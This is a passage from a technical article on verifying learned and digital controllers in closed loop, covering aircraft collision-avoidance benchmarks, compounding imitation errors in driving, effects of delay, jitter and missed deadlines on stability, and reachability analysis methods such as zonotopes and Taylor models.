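Sheikhi and Bak also point out that no advisory system can be safe against an intruder that is faster than the ownship and keeps turning towards it. A closed-loop result therefore always depends on what the environment is allowed to do. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that two simplified systems were safe, then gradually loosened the limits on how the aircraft accelerate and turn until the proof failed. This gave the range of behavior the systems could tolerate.

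One of those systems was VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues built it as an open-source example in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They based it loosely on an early prototype for airliners, but it is not the system that airliners will carry. A version of it is among the benchmarks in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe.

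In this benchmark, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, and the ownship is descending towards it. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. An advisory such as "do not descend" lets the pilot choose an upward acceleration of 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 g (about 8.1, 9.4 or 10.7 feet per second squared).

With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the system for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, but both found a violation for a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together at each step. The networks were identical in both cases, so they had the same output properties.

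A rough calculation shows how close the two cases are. It starts at 129 feet and assumes that the system tells the pilot to stop descending from the first second on:

| Seconds | Distance, middle acceleration (feet) | Distance, weakest acceleration (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129.0 | 129.0 |
| 1 | 111.2 | 110.5 |
| 2 | 102.8 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 103.8 | 97.7 |

A difference of 1.3 feet per second squared in the pilot's response determines whether the system meets its requirement. The system passed with both pilots at a slower initial descent of 19.5 feet per second and failed with both at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second.

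The "worst" choice here is the one that looks worst at the time, which may not lead to the worst outcome later. The tools that tried this case did not search every sequence of choices a pilot could make, so the successful proof at 19.5 feet per second does not cover all pilots. The violations are still real, since the pilot may make those choices. The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a near-collision. When the distance falls below 100 feet in the table, the aircraft are still about 22 seconds from being close horizontally.

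### How small errors compound

The ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate a table. Many other learned controllers, including the network in the airplane benchmark, imitate an expert, which can be a person or an existing controller. Developers usually train and test such a controller on situations the expert encountered. When the controller runs the system itself, its mistakes can lead to situations the expert never encountered, and its test score is no evidence of how it will behave there.

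Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can matter. Let ε be the probability that the imitator makes a mistake at any one step, measured on the expert's situations. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each bad step cost 1. If mistakes have no lasting effect, the expected cost is εT. In the worst case, however, the imitator never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1. The probability of a first mistake at a given step is at most ε, so adding up over all steps gives at most

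ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

This grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the additional cost, T²ε, has the same form.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and T is 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. If mistakes don't compound, we expect about one bad step per run. The bound is 1,000 bad steps, which is every step in the run, so in this case it rules out nothing.

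The bound is a worst case. On average, an imitator that never recovers makes a mistake in about 63 percent of its runs and gets about 368 of the 1,000 steps wrong. One that always recovers within ten steps averages at most about ten wrong. Both would score 99.9 percent on the expert's data. Their safety depends on whether they can recover, and a test that never puts them in a bad situation can't measure that.

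### Recorded drives and closed-loop driving

Researchers in automated driving have tested this difference repeatedly, because developers have large collections of recorded drives. In a recorded-data test (also called open-loop or offline), the software receives recorded sensor data, and testers compare its output with what the human driver did. If the software steers towards the ditch, the next image still shows the car in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the software's actions move the car and so determine the sensor data the software receives next.

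Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran offline and closed-loop tests on three networks that steer a car from camera images, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Many safety violations in the closed-loop tests did not show up as large steering errors in the offline tests, where small errors could not accumulate. They looked for conditions under which offline tests could safely replace closed-loop ones, but found none in which the two would agree with a probability above 71 percent.

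A planner, the software that chooses the path a car will follow, can score well on recorded data and still drive poorly. The usual score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation in 2023 between this error and closed-loop driving quality, and that the planner ranked first on recorded data in a 2023 competition did poorly in closed loop. Another group reached top scores on a popular dataset with a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

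Newer results confirm that displacement error is a poor guide to closed-loop performance. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) again found almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop scores. Wang and colleagues compared seven planners on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. UniAD had the smallest displacement error but the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score but ranked fourth on displacement error. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, though their table gives about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

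Better scores on recorded data predict better closed-loop driving to some extent. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a planned path by following it for four seconds through recorded traffic. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the drivable area loses most or all of its points, and the rest of the score depends on progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving score. *Pseudo-Simulation* also reports a strong correlation for its method, which scores two four-second stretches to approximate eight seconds of closed-loop driving.

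The 0.90 comes from only eight planners, whose results Wang and colleagues collected from published papers. There were exceptions, such as SafeDrive, which had the best collision score on recorded data and ranked third overall, but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for overly cautious driving. That is doubtful because the comparison's scoring rules leave slow driving out of the driving score, although a cautious car could still run out of time.

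A high driving score isn't proof of safety either. On Bench2Drive, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score for that route by 0.6, so a car can crash and keep more than half its points. A safety requirement would count every such collision as a failure. The best of the eight planners scored 89 out of 100 but completed only 70 percent of the routes without an infraction. The correlation therefore shows that recorded-data scores can help rank planners by average performance, but not whether any of them is safe.

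*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why tests on recorded data disagree with closed-loop tests. Recorded data contains situations a human driver got into, not those the software would get into. Displacement error penalizes good alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Other road users in a recording do not react to what the software does. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the low-level control that turns a planned path into steering and braking, so some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the closed-loop test. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) considers closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving, but says it has to be done in simulation for safety. It also criticizes researchers for moving a comfort check into closed-loop tests without asking whether it still measures the same thing.

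### What output tests are good for

Output tests remain useful, partly because they are practical to run. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that tests on recorded data take little computing and are easy to repeat, while closed-loop simulation can take hours per model and its results vary between runs. Proofs of output properties have also become routine. In 2017, proving property φ1 for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks took more than four days of computing. The ten ACAS Xu properties, including φ1, now form one benchmark of 186 checks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which allows just under two minutes per check.

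Checks on a controller's outputs also find real faults. Katz and colleagues found an input that violates property φ8, where the network's advisory differed from the lookup table's. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In the experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues, every large offline error led to a severe safety violation in the closed loop. Failing an offline test was therefore strong evidence that those steering networks were dangerous, although passing gave little assurance that they were safe.

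A failed output test can also be a false alarm. Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the violations were acceptable because the networks are designed to favor repeating the previous advisory. Whether an output test passes or fails, its value depends on how well the property reflects what the aircraft will do next.

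Output properties derived from the physics can be much more useful. Julian and colleagues derived one for VerticalCAS by defining an advisory as "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, a stronger or opposite advisory can still prevent a near-collision. If the system always chooses a safeable advisory when there is one, an encounter that starts out safeable stays that way. Checking a whole encounter then reduces to checking single outputs. The team split this check into 42,032 queries, and the program from *Reluplex* found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, about 9 percent. Some may be harmless, because the method slightly overestimates the unsafe regions.

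Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this idea into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start with rules that define which actions are acceptable in each state, and a proof that any controller that obeys the rules keeps the loop safe forever. For a car following another car, for example, full braking is always acceptable, but other accelerations are acceptable only under certain conditions on distance and speed. The remaining task is to prove that the network always picks an acceptable action, which is an output property. If it does, the safety proof guarantees that the network keeps the loop safe forever.

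They applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", with the intruder in level flight. Two networks passed and six failed. One of the six issued an advisory to descend after an advisory to climb, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

Someone has to find a proof about the closed loop for each new plant before the method can produce the output property. Like the earlier safety proof it relies on, Teuber and colleagues' guarantee for the two safe networks also doesn't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, which made up most of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues had found.

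## How can timing alone make a safe controller unsafe?

An output property relates a measurement to an action but doesn't specify when the action takes effect. Two copies of a controller can therefore have the same output properties even if one keeps its plant near the target and the other pushes it further away with every correction. The difference can come from a delay, variation in the delay, or a computer that sometimes fails to finish in time.

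### One control law with and without a delay

Consider a water tank with a pump that can add or remove water. The water is x centimetres above its target level, and the pump changes the level at rate u, so the plant is x′ = u. The control law is u = −g·x, where the gain g sets how strongly the controller reacts. With g = 1.5 per second, it responds to an excess of 1 centimetre by lowering the level at 1.5 centimetres per second.

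Suppose the controller measures the level once a second and holds each action until the next one. The table compares a pump that responds immediately with one that responds a full second after the measurement. Both start at a level of 1 with the pump off:

| Seconds | Level, no delay | Level, one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.063 | −1.25 |
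| 5 | −0.031 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 3.625 |

The error halves every second without the delay, but with it the swings keep growing. Between seconds 2 and 3, for example, the water is already too low, but the pump keeps removing it because the controller is acting on a reading of 1 taken a second earlier.

To find where the limit lies, write x_k for the level at the k-th measurement and h for the control period. Without a delay,

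x_(k+1) = (1 − gh)·x_k,

so the error shrinks if gh is between 0 and 2. With a delay of one period,

x_(k+1) = x_k − gh·x_(k−1).

Substituting x_k = λ^k gives λ² − λ + gh = 0. When gh is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √(gh), so the level oscillates. The oscillation dies out only if gh is below 1. At gh = 1.5, the swings grow by about 22 percent per second on average.

A loop is stable if it settles back to its target after a disturbance. An unstable loop will eventually leave any safe range, but a stable loop can also leave it before settling. With gh = 0.8, the delayed tank is stable, yet from the same start its level drops to −0.76 before settling. Without the delay, the level never drops below the target. If the level must stay above −0.5, adding the delay is enough to violate the requirement.

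Delay can make the loop unstable even when the controller measures continuously. If the pump always responds to the level τ seconds ago, the loop is stable only if gτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, a limit stated in *An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (2024). For g = 1.5, continuous feedback is therefore stable only with delays below about 1.05 seconds. At the limit, the level swings in a regular wave and the delay equals a quarter of a cycle. The pump then runs at its highest rate as the level passes its target and stops when the level is furthest away, so the swings neither grow nor shrink.

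### Delay margin and jitter margin

Real delays vary, and a loop that is stable for every constant delay in a range may become unstable when the delay varies within that range. *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control* (Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2004) defines a margin for each case. The delay margin is the largest constant delay for which the loop is stable. The jitter margin is the largest J for which the loop is stable under every sequence of delays between L and L + J, where L is the shortest possible delay.

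The tank shows why the two differ. If an action takes effect Δ seconds after its measurement, the previous action runs for Δ seconds and the new one for the remaining h − Δ:

x_(k+1) = x_k − gΔ·x_(k−1) − g(h − Δ)·x_k.

For a constant delay Δ of up to one period, this loop is stable if gΔ is below 1 and gh is below 2 + 2gΔ. With g = 1.5 and one measurement per second, the delay margin is therefore 0.67 seconds, so the loop is safe with no delay or with a constant delay of 0.6 seconds. But if the delay alternates between 0 and 0.6 seconds, successive measurements of the level are 1, −0.5, −1.1, 0.55 and 1.21, and the swings grow by 10 percent every two seconds.

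Shortening a delay can also make a system unstable. At gh = 2.2, the tank is unstable without a delay and stable with a constant delay of 0.3 periods. Engineers therefore can't test only the longest delay and assume that shorter ones are safe.

One remedy is to make the delay constant. The tank is stable again if the computer always changes the pump rate 0.6 seconds after the measurement. Many industrial systems apply every action exactly at the end of its period, a scheme known as logical execution time. This removes the jitter but adds the longest delay, which would make this tank unstable unless the designer lowered the gain until gh was below 1.

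Cervin and colleagues use a theorem by Kao and Lincoln to compute a lower bound on the jitter margin. In one example, they compare two controllers for the same plant, both with a period of 10 ms. A PID controller, the most common industrial type, has a delay margin of 7.8 ms but a jitter margin of at most 3.7 ms. A controller designed for a 5 ms delay has a delay margin of 15.5 ms, and its jitter margin peaks at 7.1 ms when the constant part of the delay is 4.8 ms.

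The theorem gives a sufficient condition, which Cervin and colleagues consider not very conservative. But for the tank with gh = 1.5, it guarantees stability only for jitter of up to 0.03 seconds, while a direct calculation gives a true limit of 0.56 seconds. The theorem is less restrictive at lower gains, and if gh is below 2/3, it allows the delay to vary freely within the whole period. For continuous feedback, a condition in the review *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (2026) guarantees stability under varying delays if g times the longest delay stays below about 1.37, which is close to the limit of 1.57 for a constant delay.

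The jitter margin also helps programmers choose a deadline. They often use the end of the period, although the control action may be needed much earlier or could come later. For the controller designed for a 5-millisecond delay, Cervin and colleagues derive a deadline of 6.4 milliseconds after the measurement, which keeps the loop stable with some reserve for further delay.

### Checking a deadline with timed automata

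Whether the computer meets such a deadline depends on how programs share the processor, not on the physics of the plant. Timed automata, the clock-based models from the pacemaker study, suit this question. Their clocks all run at the same rate, and their switching rules can compare a clock with a whole number and reset it to zero.

These restrictions make a complete check possible. In the early 1990s, Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that the infinitely many possible clock readings fall into a finite number of groups, and that all readings in a group allow the same sequences of later steps. A program can therefore explore every group. UPPAAL, a model checker developed at the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, works with larger sets called zones, defined by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. UPPAAL can check whether the system can reach a bad mode, whether a condition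 always holds, whether one event always leads to another, and whether the system can get stuck. The pacemaker team used it for their model of the device and the heart.

For example, suppose a control job has to meet the 6.4-millisecond deadline and needs between 5 and 5.5 milliseconds of computing. A logging job on the same processor takes up to 1 millisecond, can start whenever the processor is free, and cannot be interrupted. The steps are as follows:

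1. Count time in tenths of a millisecond, so that all limits are whole numbers.
2. Model the control job as an automaton that takes a measurement every 100 units, resets a clock y, waits for the processor and then computes for 50 to 55 units.
3. Model the logging job as a second automaton that can occupy the processor for up to 10 units.
4. Ask whether the control job can still be unfinished when y exceeds 64.

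If the logging job starts just as the measurement is due, the action may come 6.5 milliseconds after the measurement, and UPPAAL would return this run as a counterexample. If the logging job takes at most 0.8 milliseconds, the longest delay is 6.3 milliseconds and the check succeeds. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem, because it occurs only when the logging job starts at the wrong moment and two computing times are both close to their worst case.

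The check depends on correct limits for the computing times. It also can't show what happens to the plant after a missed deadline, because it tracks only clocks, not physical quantities such as the water level in a tank.

### Missed deadlines

Companies do not always design their systems to meet every deadline. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, several of them engineers at Bosch, report in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (2020) that many industrial systems are designed to run at a processor load above 80 percent to save money. Designers plan for average computing times plus a safety margin, so a controller may miss several deadlines in a row during a short overload.

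A weakly hard guarantee limits such misses. It might state that a job misses at most two deadlines in any four consecutive periods, or never more than two in a row. The effect on the plant also depends on two choices about what the computer does after a miss:

- **The action:** it can hold the previous action or set the action to zero.
- **The unfinished job:** it can kill the job and start again from a new measurement, let the job finish and skip the next one, or let it finish and queue the next one behind it.

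Take the tank again with a one-second period and a one-period delay, but with a gain of 0.8, so that it is stable when the computer meets every deadline. After a miss, the computer holds the pump rate and kills the job. If v is the change in level that the current action causes per period, each period changes the pair (x, v) as follows:

- Deadline met: (x, v) becomes (x + v, −0.8x).
- Deadline missed: (x, v) becomes (x + v, v).

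The next table shows what happens when the same pattern repeats forever. The last column gives the long-run factor by which the swings change with each repetition:

| Repeated pattern | Share missed | Factor per repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0% | 0.89 |
| Miss, hit | 50% | 0.89 |
| Miss, hit, hit | 33% | 0.80 |
| Miss, hit, hit, hit | 25% | 1.09 |
| Miss, miss, hit | 67% | 0.89 |
| Miss, miss, hit, hit | 50% | 1.85 |

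The tank is stable when the computer misses two of every three deadlines but unstable when it misses one of every four. Adding a hit to the repeating pattern "miss, miss, hit" also makes the loop unstable, although the loop is stable both under the original pattern and when the computer meets every deadline.

Suppose the level starts at 1 and the pump lowers it by 0.8 per period. During two misses and a hit, the level falls to 0.2, −0.6 and −1.4. The hit used the reading of −0.6, so the pump now raises the level by 0.48 per period. If two misses and a hit follow, this action runs for three periods and brings the level to 0.04, almost on target. If an extra hit comes first, it measures the level at −1.4, its lowest point, and the pump then raises the level by 1.12 per period. Two misses keep this stronger action running for three periods, and the level overshoots to 2.44.

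Checking each pattern separately is therefore not enough. The standard tool for covering all permitted sequences is the joint spectral radius. Write A_H for the matrix that describes a period with a hit and A_M for one with a miss. If the computer can miss up to n deadlines in a row, every possible history is a chain of blocks from the set

Σ = {A_H, A_H·A_M, A_H·A_M², …, A_H·A_Mⁿ}.

The spectral radius of a matrix is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which gives the long-run growth factor when the matrix is applied repeatedly. The joint spectral radius extends this to a set of matrices. Of all products of m blocks, the one with the largest spectral radius gives an average growth factor per block, and the joint spectral radius is the limit of this average as m goes to infinity. The loop is stable under every permitted sequence exactly when this limit is below 1.

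No general algorithm can compute this number exactly, so Maggio and colleagues compute bounds. An upper bound below 1 proves stability, and a lower bound above 1 proves that some permitted sequence makes the loop unstable. Otherwise the answer is unknown. They applied the method to an unstable system, similar to a self-balancing scooter, and to a motor for electric power steering. The table gives the number of consecutive misses for which they proved stability:

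| After a miss | Unstable system | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, kill | 1 | Any number |
| Zero, skip | 1 | 17 |
| Zero, queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold, kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold, skip | 2 | 1 |
| Hold, queue | 0 | 0 |

The unstable system tolerates more missed deadlines when the last control action is held, because it falls over without one. The motor is stable by itself, so switching the action off is safer than holding an outdated one. Killing the late job looks best for both, but Maggio and colleagues warn that this is often impractical, because the computer has to undo any half-finished changes to the controller's memory and the restarted job may well run late again.

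Limiting only the number of consecutive misses is also pessimistic, because it allows another burst of misses right after a single hit. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* extends the stability analysis to more general limits, including combinations of several limits.

### Controllers designed to miss deadlines

If engineers know which misses can occur, they can design the controller for them. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) represents all permitted sequences of hits and misses as a graph and searches for a controller that is provably stable along every path. The search can produce one fixed control law or a switching controller, which changes its gains according to the recent misses. In one switching design, the gain on the pendulum's angle rises from 0.16 after a hit to 0.36 after three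 misses.

They tested both kinds on a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, with a control period of 5 milliseconds and deliberately injected misses. For comparison, they ran the pendulum's original controller and an LQR controller, a standard optimal design that takes no account of misses. The table shows the average share of time the pendulum stayed within about 11 degrees of upright, over 100 runs of roughly two minutes each. "Maximum" means that a miss occurred whenever the limit allowed one, and "random" that it then occurred with probability one half:

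| After a miss | Limit | Misses | LQR | Original | Fixed | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, kill | 7 in 10 | Maximum | 18% | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Hold, kill | 3 in 5 | Random | 23% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Hold, kill | 3 in 5 | Maximum | 52% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero, skip | 3 in 5 | Maximum | 97% | 79% | 97% | 100% |

The new controllers did well in all four settings, while each of the older ones failed badly in at least one. The original controller did about as well as the new ones when the computer set the action to zero and killed the job after a miss, so a controller designed without considering misses does not always fail. When the computer held the action instead, the LQR controller did worse with random misses than with the maximum number, as the tank does with some patterns of misses.

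A proof of stability was a poor guide to how well the original controller performed. With the action held, Seidel and colleagues could prove it stable for up to three misses in five, yet the real pendulum was upright for only 82 percent of the time with the maximum number of misses. The proof concerns a simplified linear model, and its upper bound on disturbance amplification was 299, compared with 7.8 and 6.2 for the new controllers. In the zero-and-kill setting, the researchers could not prove the original controller stable, but it kept the pendulum upright for 96 percent of the time.

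### Why four tools disagreed about one pendulum

In the 2026 competition, immrax disagreed with three other tools on a benchmark in which a pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright. A neural network must bring it to 1 radian or less within half a second, then keep it between 0 and 1 radian until one second has passed.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which model the 0.05-second hold, proved that the network does this. immrax, which models continuous feedback instead, found that the pendulum can still be beyond 1 radian after half a second. Sasaki and colleagues attribute such differences to the timing model. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same disagreement from a year earlier, when immrax first took part.

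Both results can be correct because they concern different loops. The tank shows how holding an action can help. With g = 0.5 and no delay, an action held for one second lowers the level from 1 to 0.5, but continuous feedback lowers it only to 0.61 because the pump slows down as the error shrinks. If the requirement is to get below 0.55 within a second, only the held version meets it. A similar effect may explain the pendulum result.

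The proof by the three tools is the one that applies to a digital controller that holds its actions, but it doesn't account for the delay before a real motor responds. The choice of timing model doesn't always matter. For example, all four tools verified the competition's cruise-control benchmark.

Faster control usually improves control but makes verification harder. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller with a stated latency of 0.02 seconds must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds. The tool CORA could verify this requirement only after the starting range was reduced to 40 percent of its original size in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the many control steps caused this difficulty, because each one can add to the approximation error.

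*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) divides the possible states into small cells and replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error. It then computes how the plant moves under continuous feedback. Because the method doesn't analyze each control step separately, a high control rate doesn't add to the work, but the result applies to a controller that reacts continuously and without delay.

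### Slow learned controllers

Large neural networks can take much longer to compute an action than the controllers in these benchmarks. The largest version of RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, has 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three actions per second. If a controller for the tank takes half a second to compute each action and starts computing the next when it finishes, its gain must stay below 2 per second. A controller with a period and delay of 5 milliseconds could use a gain of up to 200 per second and correct errors far more quickly.

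Robot developers often have a large model plan a short sequence of actions at once. The robot carries out that sequence while the model computes the next one. This makes the movements smoother, but the robot doesn't react to new measurements any sooner. A verifier has to treat the whole sequence as running without feedback, starting from a measurement that was already old when the first action began.

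The simplest way to include latency in a proof is to count the action already under way as part of the state, as Maggio and colleagues and Seidel and colleagues do. This turns the delayed loop into an ordinary loop with more variables, and it also works when the controller is a neural network. If the latency varies, the proof must cover every latency in a stated range, including changes in latency from one step to the next. Braking rules for cars similarly allow for a reaction time. Safety filters, which override dangerous actions, must remain valid between samples.

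The controller can also compensate for a known delay by predicting the state in which its action will take effect. In the tank with gh = 1.5 and a one-second delay, the controller has the current pump rate and can calculate the level one second ahead. If the control law uses this predicted level, the tank behaves as it would without the delay, and the error halves every second after the first. The loop is stable as long as the real pump changes the level between 0.67 and 1.67 times as fast as the controller assumes. If the latency varies, the controller also needs to determine how far ahead to predict.

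These methods cannot yet verify large models in the closed loop. The networks in the 2026 competition had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. For a much larger model, engineers can still measure the latency on the actual hardware and check whether a smaller, faster controller keeps the plant safe while the model computes. However, a later response may be slower than any they measured, and a proof based on the longest measured latency would not cover it.

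## Can every state the system might reach be computed?

The tools that verified the competition's pendulum used reachability analysis. They computed an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the loop can enter from any permitted start, rather than simulating starting states one at a time. No algorithm can compute the exact reachable set for every hybrid automaton, so the practical difficulty is keeping the over-approximation small enough for a proof.

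### Why no exact algorithm exists

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved this limit in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998, first presented in 1995) by making a very simple automaton imitate a two-counter machine. This is a program that can only add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and check whether a counter is zero. Such a machine can still carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will ever stop.

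The automaton stores each counter in a clock. Counter values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 can correspond to clock values of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, so subtracting 1 from the counter means doubling the clock value. This takes one extra variable that can run at rate 1 or rate 2. Suppose the automaton works in rounds of 4 seconds and the clock stands at 0.5:

1. The clock reaches 4 after 3.5 seconds and restarts from zero. At that moment, the extra variable starts from zero at rate 2.
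2. When the round ends half a second later, the clock is back at 0.5 and the extra variable is at 1.
3. In the next round, the extra variable runs at rate 1 and reaches 4 after 3 seconds. The automaton restarts the clock at that moment, so the clock ends the round at 1.

A similar sequence halves the value. If an algorithm could always decide whether the automaton reaches the mode that stands for "stop", it could also always decide whether the machine stops, which no algorithm can do. The proof also works if the extra variable is a stopwatch, which either runs at rate 1 or stands still.

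The theorem rules out an exact algorithm for all hybrid automata, but its construction needs unlimited precision. A counter value of 50 corresponds to a clock value of about 0.000000000000002, and no physical clock is that exact, so the theorem doesn't show that real plants behave like computers.

Exact algorithms exist for narrower classes. Henzinger and colleagues give one for automata in which each variable's rate of change stays within fixed limits in each mode, no rule compares variables with different rate limits, and a variable is reset whenever its rate limits change. Few plants meet the last condition. For example, when a pump switches off, the water level starts to fall from its current height.

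Proofs are still possible because an over-approximation of the reachable states is enough. It can also prove that the system reaches a goal, because if the whole computed set lies inside the target at the deadline, every trajectory is there too.

### Moving a whole set through the loop

Most tools use set propagation, which works like a simulation with a set of states in place of a single state. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, describe the method behind JuliaReach. In each control period, the tool does the following:

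1. It takes the set of states that are possible at the sampling instant.
2. It computes a set that contains every action the network could choose in those states.
3. It computes a set that contains every state the plant could enter before the next sampling instant while holding one of those actions.
4. It checks this set against the requirement.
5. It keeps the states that are possible at the next sampling instant and starts again.

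The simplest way to store a set of states is as a box, with an interval for each variable. A speed between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, for example, gives a distance between 3 and 3.02 metres after 0.1 seconds. Boxes are fast to compute with, but they don't record how variables depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

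A zonotope records linear relations. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_p, called generators, and contains all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_p·g_p, with each α between −1 and 1.

With its centre at the origin and generators (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), the zonotope is a thin slanted strip in which the second variable nearly equals the first. The smallest box around it has 11 times the area and includes many combinations of values that cannot occur. Zonotopes are also compact to store, since one with p generators in n dimensions takes only n(p + 1) numbers (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). A 12-dimensional box has 4,096 corners but can be stored as a zonotope using 156 numbers.

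Zonotopes have flat sides, whereas the reachable set of a nonlinear plant is usually curved. A Taylor model can follow the curve because it consists of a polynomial and an error interval. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, for example, sin x can be represented by the polynomial x − x³/6 with an error interval of ±0.0003.

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them in every control period. For example, the Taylor model −0.5a² + 3a ± 0.1, with a between −1 and 1, has values from −3.6 to 2.6. The tool converts it to a zonotope by keeping the linear part, 3a, and replacing −0.5a² with its range, −0.5 to 0, which widens the values to between −3.6 and 3.1. Schilling and colleagues warn that such losses of precision quickly add up until the result is useless. They reduce the loss by keeping the Taylor model of the plant's state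 from the previous period and replacing only the actions in it.

CORA avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) introduced an efficient form of these sets in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*. The coefficients α can appear as powers and products as well as on their own. For example, the points (α, α²) form a curve that an ordinary zonotope can only enclose in a wider shape.

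### The wrapping effect

Even when a tool computes each step perfectly, storing the result can enlarge it. Suppose a plant turns every state by 45 degrees around the origin in each step, and the starting set is a square with sides of length 1. After one step, the square stands on its corner and is √2 wide, so the smallest upright box around it has sides of about 1.41. The tool then turns this whole box, encloses it in another box, and so on:

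| Turns | Side of the computed box | Side of the true set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 |

After eight turns, every state is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the true set and has 256 times its area. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse. If the plant makes the same full circle in 360 steps of one degree, the box ends up about 480 times as wide as the true set.

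A zonotope avoids this problem with rotation because the tool can turn the generators and store the tilted square exactly. However, each new disturbance adds generators, so the tool must eventually replace many of them with a few larger ones, which enlarges the set again.

For linear plants, tools can avoid the effect by computing each set directly from the starting set. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that no known algorithm avoids it for nonlinear plants. Users therefore have to tune settings such as the step size, and a tool may fail to verify a safe system if they are poorly chosen.

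### Keeping the link between state and action

An even larger error can arise between the controller and the plant. Take the water tank with a gain of 0.5, one measurement per second and no delay. The controller lowers a level of x by 0.5x each period, which halves it. Suppose the level starts between −1 and 1, so the first action changes it by between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores these two ranges separately has to allow for a high level together with an action that raises it further, so it puts the next level between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten periods, its range is ±58, while the true range is ±0.001, so the tool can't prove that the controller works well.

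Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this with linear relaxation, which bounds the network's output with linear functions of its input instead of fixed numbers. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(z + 1). These bounds are not exact. At z = 0, they allow any output from 0 to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Combining such bounds layer by layer gives two linear functions of the network's input, one that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it.

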